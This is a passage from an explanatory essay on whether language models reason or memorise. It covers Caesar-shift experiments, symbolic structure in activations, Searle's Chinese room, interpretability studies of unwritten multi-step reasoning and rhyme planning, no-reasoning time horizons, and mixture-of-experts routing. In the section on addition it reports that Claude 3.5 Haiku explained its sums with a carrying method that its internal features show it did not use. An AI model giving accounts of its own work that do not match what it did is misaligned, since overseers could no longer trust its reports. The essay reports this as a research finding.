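Moving back 25 places gives the same letter as moving forward one, so a model that counts can take the shorter direction. Suppose each single move goes wrong 1% of the time and the word has seven letters. A shift of 3 takes 21 moves, and the chance of making them all correctly is 0.99²¹, or 81%. A shift of 12 takes 84 moves, and the chance drops to 43%. A shift of 25 takes only seven moves forward, so the chance is 93%. A model that counts should therefore do worst with shifts in the middle of the range, which is also where memorized examples of shift 13 should help.

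Prabhakar and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 with prompts that asked for steps, and found all three influences. Changing only the probability of the decoded text raised GPT-4's accuracy from 26% to 70%. A program that carried out the procedure exactly would be equally accurate whether or not the result was a common word. But for a model that relied on memory alone, the extra counting would not make a shift of 4 harder than a shift of 2. They concluded that the models' performance reflects both memorization and a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning.

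All three models predate the first reasoning models, so their scores are out of date. The method is still useful because it estimates how much each influence contributes instead of requiring an all-or-nothing verdict. These estimates can differ between models.

### Approximate symbols

The internal workings of the models give another reason to doubt a sharp boundary. People usually describe reasoning as manipulating symbols, but a network contains only vectors. If a model represented "4 − 7" by adding up the vectors for its parts, it couldn't distinguish it from "7 − 4", because both would have the same sum.

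McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether models solve this problem by combining each element with its position. They used a formula that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, one of the team, had proposed in 1990:

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for an element, such as the number 4, and rᵢ is the vector for its role, such as "first number". ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a table. The formula adds up the tables for all the elements, and W and b convert the sum into a vector of the right size. In the simplest case, with A = 1 and C = 3, the pair "CA" becomes [3, 1] and "AC" becomes [1, 3]. In general W stretches and rotates the result, so the vector still encodes the order, but a person can't see it by looking at the numbers.

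The researchers fitted the formula to the internal vectors of seven open models. In one of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, they also replaced the model's vectors for the input with the formula's output in every layer, then let the model continue. The tasks included sums like 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, short programs and changes to the grammar of a sentence. Accuracy fell by at most 2.36%, in arithmetic, according to The Insider's Russian news report on the study, *Нейросети сами научились определять роли членов предложения для «понимания» текста*.

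They could also edit the structure. If the input was "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they could move "clever" from the doctor's role to the lawyer's, and the model would then behave as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". According to The Insider, such edits worked in 90% of cases on average. The formula also worked for combinations that the researchers had left out when fitting it, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. This would not happen if the model stored each combination of word and role separately.

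The formula's output only approximates the model's vectors. The researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from a model's vector for the full stop at its end. This network often did better when it received the formula's output instead of the real vector. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the models do have a symbolic structure but realise it imperfectly, and that the formula removes the noise. If so, a symbolic description is approximately accurate, and only the vectors will explain the rest of what the model does. In Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), McCoy compares the symbolic structure in large models to a pointillist painting, which looks like separate dots up close and forms a picture from further away.

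The study explains how a model can store a problem in an orderly form. It explains less about how the model then solves the problem, since a system that matched patterns would also benefit from tracking which number came first.

### Wet storms and correct sums

People who grant all of this may still say that a language model only simulates reasoning. The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known version of this objection in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following rules for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. The person could give excellent replies without understanding any of them, and Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position. He argued that simulating understanding does not produce it, just as simulating a rainstorm does not make anything wet.

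The usual reply is that this depends on what the program simulates. A simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet because it contains no water. But a simulated calculation of 17 × 24 − 39 gives 369, which the shop can use to fill its orders. A program that simulates a chess player can also win a real game.

Searle could accept the calculation and still object that "369" refers to eggs only for the people who read it, and that the program manipulates symbols without knowing what they are about. His opponent could accept that too, because whether a model understands its steps and whether those steps produce its answer are separate questions. Searle's comparison with a simulated rainstorm bears on whether the model understands, but it gives no reason to doubt that a model that writes 408 and then subtracts 39 has done a subtraction.

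Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, go further and argue that a model's imitation of reasoning is itself reasoning. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and say it can be purely a matter of behaviour. Reasoning models imitate a person thinking aloud, but they also build on what they have written and correct some of their mistakes. On this view, that makes the imitation function as reasoning.

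Kempt and Lavie criticize the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced in 2021 for systems that recombine language without understanding it. They think the phrase suited earlier models but no longer fits, because a parrot learns nothing from its own utterances. They also point out that people learn much of their reasoning by copying others, and often use methods whose principles they don't fully understand.

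Proponents of this view concede that simulated reasoning is only part of what people do when they reason. They also concede that the models lack common sense and grounding, meaning a connection between words and experience of the world. This makes the models' reasoning brittle, because an odd input can throw it off and one wrong step can spoil the result.

Critics consider these gaps decisive. Kempt and Lavie discuss Felin and Holweg (2024), who distinguish computation, which relates inputs to outputs, from causal reasoning, which starts from a theory of how the world works. Suppose the shop in the egg problem sells Easter decorations, and 39 of the eggs arrive with cracks painted on them. Someone who knows that painted cracks don't damage eggs won't subtract them, but a system that relies on the form of the problem might, because the two stories look so similar. Kempt and Lavie answer that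 the models' ability to correct themselves suggests more capacity than this criticism allows. They add that comparing models with Newton is unfair, since most people also reason from experience and make mistakes.

They also cite Van Rooij and colleagues (2024), who use a mathematical proof to argue that recreating human-level cognition by computation would take impossible amounts of resources. Even if that is right, an existing model could still reason about eggs, because a system can reason about some things without matching a person at everything.

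The weak point in Kempt and Lavie's argument is their definition. A pocket calculator also solves problems and gives its user new information. If it doesn't count as reasoning, the phrase "one's own intellectual capacity" must be what excludes it, and Searle disputes that a language model has such a capacity. Their point about brittleness is more useful in practice because researchers can test it, for example by painting the cracks on.

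### Playing a part

In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest talking about simulation differently, by describing a chatbot as playing a character. We can then say that the character believes or wants something without saying the same of the network that produces its lines.

One of their examples is a game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a model can answer every question consistently without having settled on one. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits its answers. If the software generates that final reply again, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. If the model had written "teapot" in a note at the start, later passes could have read the note, and the choice would have been fixed. One written word can therefore be enough to make a model actually keep track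 of an object instead of only playing someone who has one in mind.

The difference is also one of degree when a model plays a careful mathematician. Kambhampati could say that its training text is full of such characters, so we should expect it to produce convincing working whether or not the answer depends on that working. Someone who sees the steps as computation could reply that playing this part well sometimes requires doing the mathematics. An actor with a script can recite a calculation without being able to multiply, but if the audience chooses the numbers, the actor has to work out the product or get it wrong. Improvising actors also rely on rehearsed routines, and a model does so more when the new numbers and steps closely resemble its training.

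## What a model works out before it writes anything

A model can settle some things before writing them down, although in a game of twenty questions it can give consistent answers without having settled on an object. A forward pass through 100 layers has room for thousands of dependent operations, and researchers can now observe and alter some of them. They have found intermediate results, plans for later words and unexpected methods of addition, none of which appear in the text. They have also begun to measure how much a model can work out without writing it down.

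### Reading and changing activations

The numbers in a model's vectors during a forward pass are its activations. To read them, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the problem from the vector at one layer. They can also use a lens, which converts a vector from a middle layer into scores for the words in the vocabulary. Or they can train a second network to rebuild the activations from millions of "features", most of them inactive at any moment. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. These methods show only that the information is there. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations partway through a pass and observe the effect on the output. They can remove part of the activations (ablation) or copy in activations from another prompt (patching). If swapping one intermediate result for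 another changes the answer to match, the model was using that result.

### Results between the layers

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the completion from a similar sentence in its training text.

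The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it no longer named one. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

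A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, so the unwritten intermediate state must have affected it. But Lindsey and colleagues also found shortcut reasoning alongside the two steps, so a model can use both routes at once to reach the same answer.

These cases show that such mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The features also come from a second network that only approximates the model.

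Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested newer Anthropic models on larger sets of prompts. They used a lens with the formula

scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the vector at some layer, norm rescales a vector, and W is the table the model uses after its last layer to turn a vector into scores. J stands in for all the layers between h and W. To calculate J, the researchers measured how small changes in h affect the model's final vectors at the same position and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. Because of this averaging, the lens picks out words that a vector makes the model more likely to say in general, even if it won't say them in the current text.

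When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the part of the vector that stands for "spider" with the part for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The table shows this and three similar swaps.

| Task | Unwritten step | Replacement | Output before | Output after |
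|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs on the animal that spins webs | spider | ant | 8 | 6 |
| Opposite of "small", in Chinese | big | long | 大 (big) | 长 (long) |
| Line to rhyme with "night" | fight | light | coming fight | morning light |
| First letter of the number of characters in a line | a number in the forties | a number in the sixties | F | S |

On 50 factual questions with one unwritten step, swaps of this kind gave the matching answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If the vector for "ant" already contained a trace of "6", the swap could have inserted the answer directly, so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves. Swaps of the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swaps of the answer, as expected if the model first finds the animal and then its number of legs.

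The order is clearer in a longer calculation, "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which Opus 4.5 correctly completes with 49. With layer depth scaled from 0 (first) to 100 (last), 21 reached the top of the lens readout at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed that these are the depths where the results matter. Although the model writes only 49, this is multi-step reasoning in the strict sense, since each result depends on the one before.

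A model can do some of this work while writing about something else. The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently evaluating 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

### A small shared workspace

Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activations that the lens picks out a workspace, after a neuroscience theory about which information the brain makes widely available. They take no position on whether the models have experiences. The workspace is small. At a typical position, about 25 of the lens's word vectors are active, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

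Much of what a model does well bypasses this workspace. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. A model can also break lines of text at the right width without a character count appearing in the lens. When the model is asked what letter the count begins with, numbers do appear there, and swapping the forties for the sixties changes the answer from F to S.

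The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens words at each position, except any that the model was about to write. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on questions with an unwritten step fell to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. On GSM8K, the ablation harmed performance much more when the model answered immediately than when it wrote out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues argue that writing a step records information the model would otherwise have to keep in the workspace.

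This evidence supports the view that written steps store intermediate results, and it comes from a large commercial model rather than a small one trained on rearrangements. It isn't conclusive, because a long solution also gives a damaged model more chances to recover from a mistake.

The lens also misses things, such as concepts that take more than one token to write. In a broader test, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, and the answer changed to match in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps of number words worked poorly, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens doesn't match how it represents them. The Hugging Face article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but the main results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

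### Choosing the end before the beginning

Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "a starving rabbit". Because a model produces one token at a time, they had expected it to improvise the line and choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. They affected the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model chose a transition that suited "habit" instead. When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, the model wrote a line ending in that word in 70% of cases.

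The ordinary architecture allows this because later tokens can attend to the keys and values stored at the line break, so a choice made there can influence the whole line. In the carrot couplet, inserting "green" worked only at the line break. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan this way or the method doesn't always detect it.

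In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same kind of preparation in a model solving word problems. They trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on artificial problems about schools, classrooms and backpacks, in which each quantity depends on others. Suppose a problem gives X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y. The shortest solution is to calculate X and then Y, ignoring E. The problems in the study contained up to 28 such quantities, with the sentences in random order.

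The model gave correct solutions to 99% of new problems like those in its training. It also solved most problems that needed 28 to 32 operations, although no training example had more than 21. The researchers used different solution templates for training and testing, and the harder set had at least 90 trillion possible templates, far too many for the model to store. The model therefore could not have relied on memorised templates. It could still have combined familiar steps in new ways, which Nadgir and colleagues showed can also produce solutions longer than any in training.

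The model's solutions hardly ever included an unnecessary quantity, so it must have worked out which quantities mattered before it wrote the first step. Probes of the activations at the end of the question confirmed this. They predicted whether a given quantity was necessary with 99.6% accuracy on problems of the lengths seen in training and 95.5% on problems with 32 operations. Probes on a network with random parameters did much worse, so the information came from training. The activations encoded which quantities depended on which others even before the question appeared, although no training solution required this for irrelevant quantities.

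Ye and colleagues didn't alter the activations, so they didn't show directly that the model uses this information. But its mistakes suggest that it does. When the model included an unnecessary quantity in a solution, the probe had usually marked that quantity as necessary before the model wrote anything, so some errors were predictable in advance.

A model that writes out its steps still needs enough layers to choose the first one. When both wrote out their steps, a model with 16 narrow layers solved harder problems than one with 4 wide layers and twice as many parameters. Pan and colleagues describe a mechanism that would explain this, from a study by Brinkmann and colleagues (2024). In that study, a small transformer finds paths through a tree by working backwards from the goal, one level per layer. Such a model can't get back to the start if it has too few layers.

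### Adding without carrying

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two main routes that run in parallel. One estimates from the numbers' rough sizes that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits and a memorised fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers then asked the model to explain briefly how it got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method in school textbooks, but the features show a different one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and that training separately shaped how it adds. The explanation also came after the answer, so it can't have helped the model reach that answer.

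The feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" is active in tables of astronomical measurements and academic references as well as in arithmetic problems. In one case, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model had learned an addition fact that it could apply in different contexts, rather than a stored answer to one sum.

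In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied individual neurons, the single numbers in the middle of a feed-forward block. They tested four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. They found that about 200 per layer, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in each layer, were enough for correct answers. Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

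Several patterns together can determine an answer that none of them determines alone. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises the scores of results from 140 to 160, and a third raises the scores of results that end in 8. Only the correct answer, 158, is raised by all three, so it gets the highest total score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work side by side and their order doesn't matter.

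An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable pattern. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems with that pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. Each problem fits several patterns, which is why accuracy didn't collapse. In a separate test on Pythia-6.9B, the researchers switched off 25 neurons per layer whose patterns fitted the problem, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. The same happened throughout the part of training they examined, so the heuristics don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

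The models also made mistakes that an exact procedure wouldn't. When Llama 3 8B got a problem wrong, the matching neurons added less to the score of the correct answer than when it got one right. A shortage of relevant heuristics didn't cause these errors, since the problems it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average.

These findings don't fully support either side of the debate, because the model computes the answer from the particular numbers in the problem but uses many memorised rules instead of one general procedure. The results may also depend on how a model splits text into tokens. The models in the study process a number such as 226 as one token, and Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that processes one digit at a time might add differently.

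This timing may explain why chains of sums are harder than single ones. In Llama 3 8B, a probe could reliably read the answer to a single sum only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. If the product in the egg problem appeared that late, only half the layers would be left for the subtraction. Opus 4.5 can evidently do three operations in one pass, but 49 appeared only just before the end.

### Two facts that have never met

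Dallas, Texas and Austin appear together in many texts, so they are a poor test of whether a model can combine facts it learned separately. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by fine-tuning models on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and, in a separate document, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

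The researchers invented 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, the training also included the combined question, both with written steps and with an immediate answer, so that the models had examples of combining facts. The test used the other 243. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts, and could mostly combine them when they wrote out the intermediate name. When they didn't write it out, they did no better than chance.

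One possible reason is that the facts are stored in the wrong layers. If a model stores the fact about Russ in layer 20 and the fact about Hay in layer 10, it finds Hay's name too late to look up the birthplace. The researchers therefore trained the first set of facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second set into higher ones. This didn't help, and neither did an extra training signal that rewarded the model for representing the spouse's name in a middle layer.

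Llama 3 8B did answer some of the questions immediately when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with one from its original training. For example, the researchers taught it the favourite programming language of a fictional person and then asked who created that language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it got about 20% of the combined questions right. It knew the invented facts almost perfectly and about 65% of the real ones, so it often failed to combine two facts even when it knew both.

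Balesni and colleagues consider the 20% result definite proof of latent two-step reasoning, since no training text could have contained the combined fact. They can't explain why one real fact makes such a difference. They suggest that the failures occur because a vector suited to producing the name "Hay" may not be suited to looking up facts about Hay. Writing the name solves this because the name then enters the next pass as ordinary input. The results also agree with those from Prystawski and colleagues' small networks, which needed written steps only for variables that had never appeared together in training.

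Studies of real facts also point to a timing problem. According to Pan and colleagues, Biran and colleagues (2024) found that many failures occurred because the model had found the intermediate fact too late in its layers. Feeding a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected some of these errors.

According to Pan and colleagues, small transformers can learn to combine facts within a single pass, but often only long after they have memorised the training examples. They learn to do this sooner if the training data contain more combined facts relative to individual ones. The amount of data they need grows exponentially with the number of facts they must chain together.

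### When blank tokens help

Larger and newer models are better at combining facts without writing out steps. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tested Gemini 3 Pro on questions that required it to combine two or three facts this way. He also tested whether adding filler tokens would help.

| Facts to combine | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 46% | 60% |
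| Three | 18% | 34% |

Greenblatt nearly doubled an existing model's accuracy on questions with three facts by adding filler, meaning tokens unrelated to the question. In the 2022 experiments with LaMDA, rows of dots had made almost no difference. Pfau and colleagues (2024) had to train models to use dots in place of written steps. Balesni and colleagues note that this training was difficult and worked only with a particular mixture of examples, some with written steps and some without.

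This doesn't conflict with the theorem that padding can't take a transformer beyond TC⁰, since a chain of three fact lookups fits easily into a fixed number of layers. The model might use the extra positions to look up several candidate facts at once, or to strengthen a weak result before it answers, but the scores alone don't show which.

### Three minutes without writing

Questions about spouses and capitals cover only a narrow part of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) wanted a measure that would apply to many kinds of task. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other areas. They used prompts and output restrictions to keep the models from writing any reasoning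 before their answers.

They then compared each model's success on a question with the time a person needs to solve it using a calculator, pencil and paper. A model's "time horizon" is the length of question that it gets right half the time. To find it, they fitted a curve that can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as questions get longer. If b were 1 and the horizon 3 minutes, the model would get 75% of one-minute questions right and 25% of nine-minute ones.

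GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, at about 3 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days. Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a doubling time of 182 days in an earlier study of software tasks, which let the models write out their reasoning. At that rate, a horizon grows about fourfold in 373 days.

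Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning, which they think has produced most of the gains since GPT-4. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different tasks, and the interval for the slower trend includes 182 days. The true difference could therefore be much smaller, or zero.

Human time is a rough measure of how much a network has to do. The researchers used recorded times or small trials for some benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times for the rest. The trend stayed roughly the same when they used only questions with measured times. A more basic problem is that a person adds a column of numbers one at a time, while a network can combine many at once. A question that takes a person three minutes may therefore need only a short chain of dependent steps inside the model.

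As a second measure, they gave each question to o3-mini, an older reasoning model, eight times and recorded the shortest reasoning that led to a correct answer. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-5.5 could answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and this figure doubled every 437 days. Some of those tokens were probably unnecessary, since reasoning models tend to write too much on easy questions. Taking the shortest of eight attempts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

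The horizon may also be too low, because reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately and a better prompt might improve their results. The test also doesn't count any improvement from filler tokens, which helped Gemini 3 Pro considerably. It could be difficult to repeat the test on GPT-6 Astra, which always reasons before answering.

Memorised answers could instead make the figures too high. If a model has already seen the answer to a question that takes a person three minutes, its success still counts as three minutes of work. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual recall, but they think enough of them require reasoning to make the horizon a good, if imperfect, measure of it.

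Balesni and colleagues cite evidence that, on real-world questions that combine two facts, memorised answers explain much, though not all, of the success of models that answer immediately. Pan and colleagues report a study in which accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three after researchers removed questions that a model could answer through a direct association. Greenblatt's 46% probably includes some answers of this kind. The gain from filler is harder to explain this way, because a model that has stored an answer shouldn't need many extra tokens to produce it. The extra positions might still help it recall a poorly learned fact.

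Memorisation affects the measured length of the horizon more directly than its growth rate. If stored answers doubled every model's horizon, GPT-5.5's true horizon would be a minute and a half, but the doubling time would still be 373 days. The measured growth rate would be too high only if newer models benefited more from memorisation than older ones, which is likely if they are larger and have trained on more text. Ward and colleagues have kept their datasets private so that future models can't train on them, but current models may already have learned from similar questions.

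## Mixture-of-experts: which parameters process each token

Memorised answers take up room in a model's parameters. An ordinary transformer uses every parameter in every forward pass, so doubling the number of parameters roughly doubles the computation per token. Mixture-of-experts models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so researchers can vary how much a model can store while holding its computation per token fixed. This bears on the dispute about reasoning, because if models solved problems by recalling stored answers, extra storage should help with mathematics about as much as with trivia.

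### How the router chooses

An ordinary layer has one feed-forward block. A mixture-of-experts layer has several, called experts, and a router that selects some of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's vector by a small table of learned numbers to get one score per expert, and keeps the k experts with the highest scores. Only those experts run, all on the same vector, and the layer adds up their outputs with weights:

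y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ(x) is the weight on that output, and the sum runs over the chosen experts. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) uses a common rule for the weights, applying softmax to the chosen experts' scores alone. Softmax is also the function that turns a model's final scores into token probabilities.

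Suppose a layer has four experts, whose scores for a token are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and runs only the two with the highest scores. The exponentials of 2 and 1 are 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 10.11, so the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. If the first number in the output is 10 for the higher-scoring expert and −2 for the other, the first number in the combined output is 0.73 × 10 − 0.27 × 2 = 6.76.

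The open model DeepSeek-V3 uses a different rule (DeepSeek, 2024). A sigmoid function first maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1, and the values for the chosen experts are then divided by their total. Scores of 2 and 1 become 0.88 and 0.73, which gives more even weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The layer also adds the output of shared experts, which process every token.

Without some correction, a router may send most tokens to a few experts. DeepSeek-V3's training therefore adds a bias to each expert's score when selecting experts. After each training step, the bias goes down by 0.001 if the expert received too many tokens and up by 0.001 if it received too few. In the example, the third expert's sigmoid score is 0.50. If its bias had risen to 0.15 and the second expert's had fallen to −0.15, the third expert's adjusted score would be 0.65, above the second's 0.58. A token's route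 can therefore depend on how many tokens each expert received during training as well as on what the token means.

### 671 billion parameters, 37 billion at a time

The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with two models that DeepSeek (2026) released later, with sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | Total | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 4.6% |
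| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |

Each of V4-Pro's 61 layers has one shared expert and 384 routed experts, and the router picks six of the routed experts for each token. A token therefore passes through 366 of the model's 23,424 routed experts.

An expert is a block of parameters within one layer. The tokens "17", "×" and "24" can each go to different experts, and the router in the next layer chooses again from a different set. The chosen experts don't exchange anything while they run, so they are not a panel of specialists discussing a question, as people often picture them. Nor does the router act as a switchboard that sends the whole egg problem to a mathematics expert. Part of the confusion comes from the word "expert", which DeepSeek also uses for whole models. Before finishing V4, it trained separate expert models on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a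 single model to imitate them.

In V4's first three layers, routing does not depend on the rest of the question. A fixed formula picks the experts from the token's number in the vocabulary, so "24" goes to the same six experts whether it refers to eggs or hours.

Routing doesn't let a model chain more steps in one pass either. The chosen experts in a layer run in parallel, so even having 384 experts in a layer doesn't add depth the way another layer would. Picking the experts with the highest scores takes a few extra operations, but a circuit of fixed depth can sort the scores, so the theoretical limits on a single pass still apply.

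### What experts specialise in

Early studies of routing seemed to contradict each other. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an analysis of the open model Mixtral showed no clear division of experts by subject, while work on the smaller open model OLMoE found experts that favoured particular domains. A study of a third model, OpenMoE, found that routing was closely tied to which token was being processed.

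More recent work suggests that many experts do not specialise by subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found experts in OLMoE's late layers that perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, and that may receive tokens from any subject. *RouterInterp* (2026) found that one expert often handles several unrelated features. There are more small topics than experts, so some topics have to share an expert. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) points out that routers are linear, so tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts, and explaining the specialisation is about as hard as explaining the vectors. The paper also found that in deeper layers, texts with unrelated meanings activated nearly the same experts, especially in reasoning models.

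In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported an even stronger form of sharing. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, into nine domains and recorded the routing in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In the layers they highlight, a "standing committee" of two to five experts ranked near the top in almost every domain. These experts received between 30% and 70.5% of the routing weight. The highest share went to four experts out of 64, which would have received about 6% under an even split. The routers often sent words such as "Which", "Suppose", "the" and "in" to committee members, but spread technical terms over many experts.

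By default, the researchers read the routing at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts usually end in the same few words, so routing that depends on the token would look alike across subjects anyway. Wang and colleagues also switched off the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time, and the model's accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12% in the three layers they highlight. They acknowledge that they did not compare this with switching off other experts. In the lowest-scoring case, the model still answered 62% of the questions but got only 3% right, far fewer than guessing among four options would give. Switching off the committee may therefore have disrupted how the model answered as well as what it knew.

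Zhou and colleagues looked inside the experts instead, at single neurons. They scored each neuron by how much it contributed to a layer's output on text from one domain:

importance = √(Σ (p · a)²) · ‖w‖

Here p is the router's weight for the expert, a is the neuron's activation, the sum runs over the tokens, and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector that carries the neuron's effect into the output. In each layer they kept the top 6.25% of neurons. Across six models, two samples of text from the same domain shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24% for samples from different domains. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6%.

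These neurons were spread unevenly over experts that also process other domains. Between 13 and 23% of experts held most of the neurons selected for one domain alone, and the router sent them more text from that domain. An expert can therefore process many subjects and still specialise partly in one, which would explain both kinds of early result. Neurons selected on multiple-choice questions and on free text from the same category overlapped by only 35% on average, which is another reason to be careful with routing patterns found only on MMLU, although Wang and colleagues did run a supplementary test on ordinary web text.

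### Phone books and shortest paths

An expert that closes brackets would be useful to a model whether it matched patterns or computed, so maps of which tokens go to which expert are weak evidence of which it does. Experiments that vary the number of experts are more informative. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained small models on invented phone books of five-letter names and eight-digit numbers. Nothing in a name helps to predict the number, so a model can only memorise the pairs. They measured the largest phone book from which each model could give at least 90% of the numbers.

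How much a model could store depended on its total number of parameters. Sparse models, which used two experts per token out of as many as 64, stored as much as ordinary "dense" models of the same total size. One sparse model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many.

A counting argument explains the result. There are 2ⁿ ways to attach yes-or-no labels to n examples, and W parameters of c bits each can encode at most 2ᶜᵂ different functions. To memorise any possible labelling, a model therefore needs at least n/c parameters in total, but it needn't use them all at once. If a router divides the examples among K experts, the number of active parameters is roughly

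n/K + K · m

where m is the length of the vectors and the second term is the router's own table. For a million examples, vectors of 100 numbers and 100 experts, this comes to 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. A dense model would have to run something like a million.

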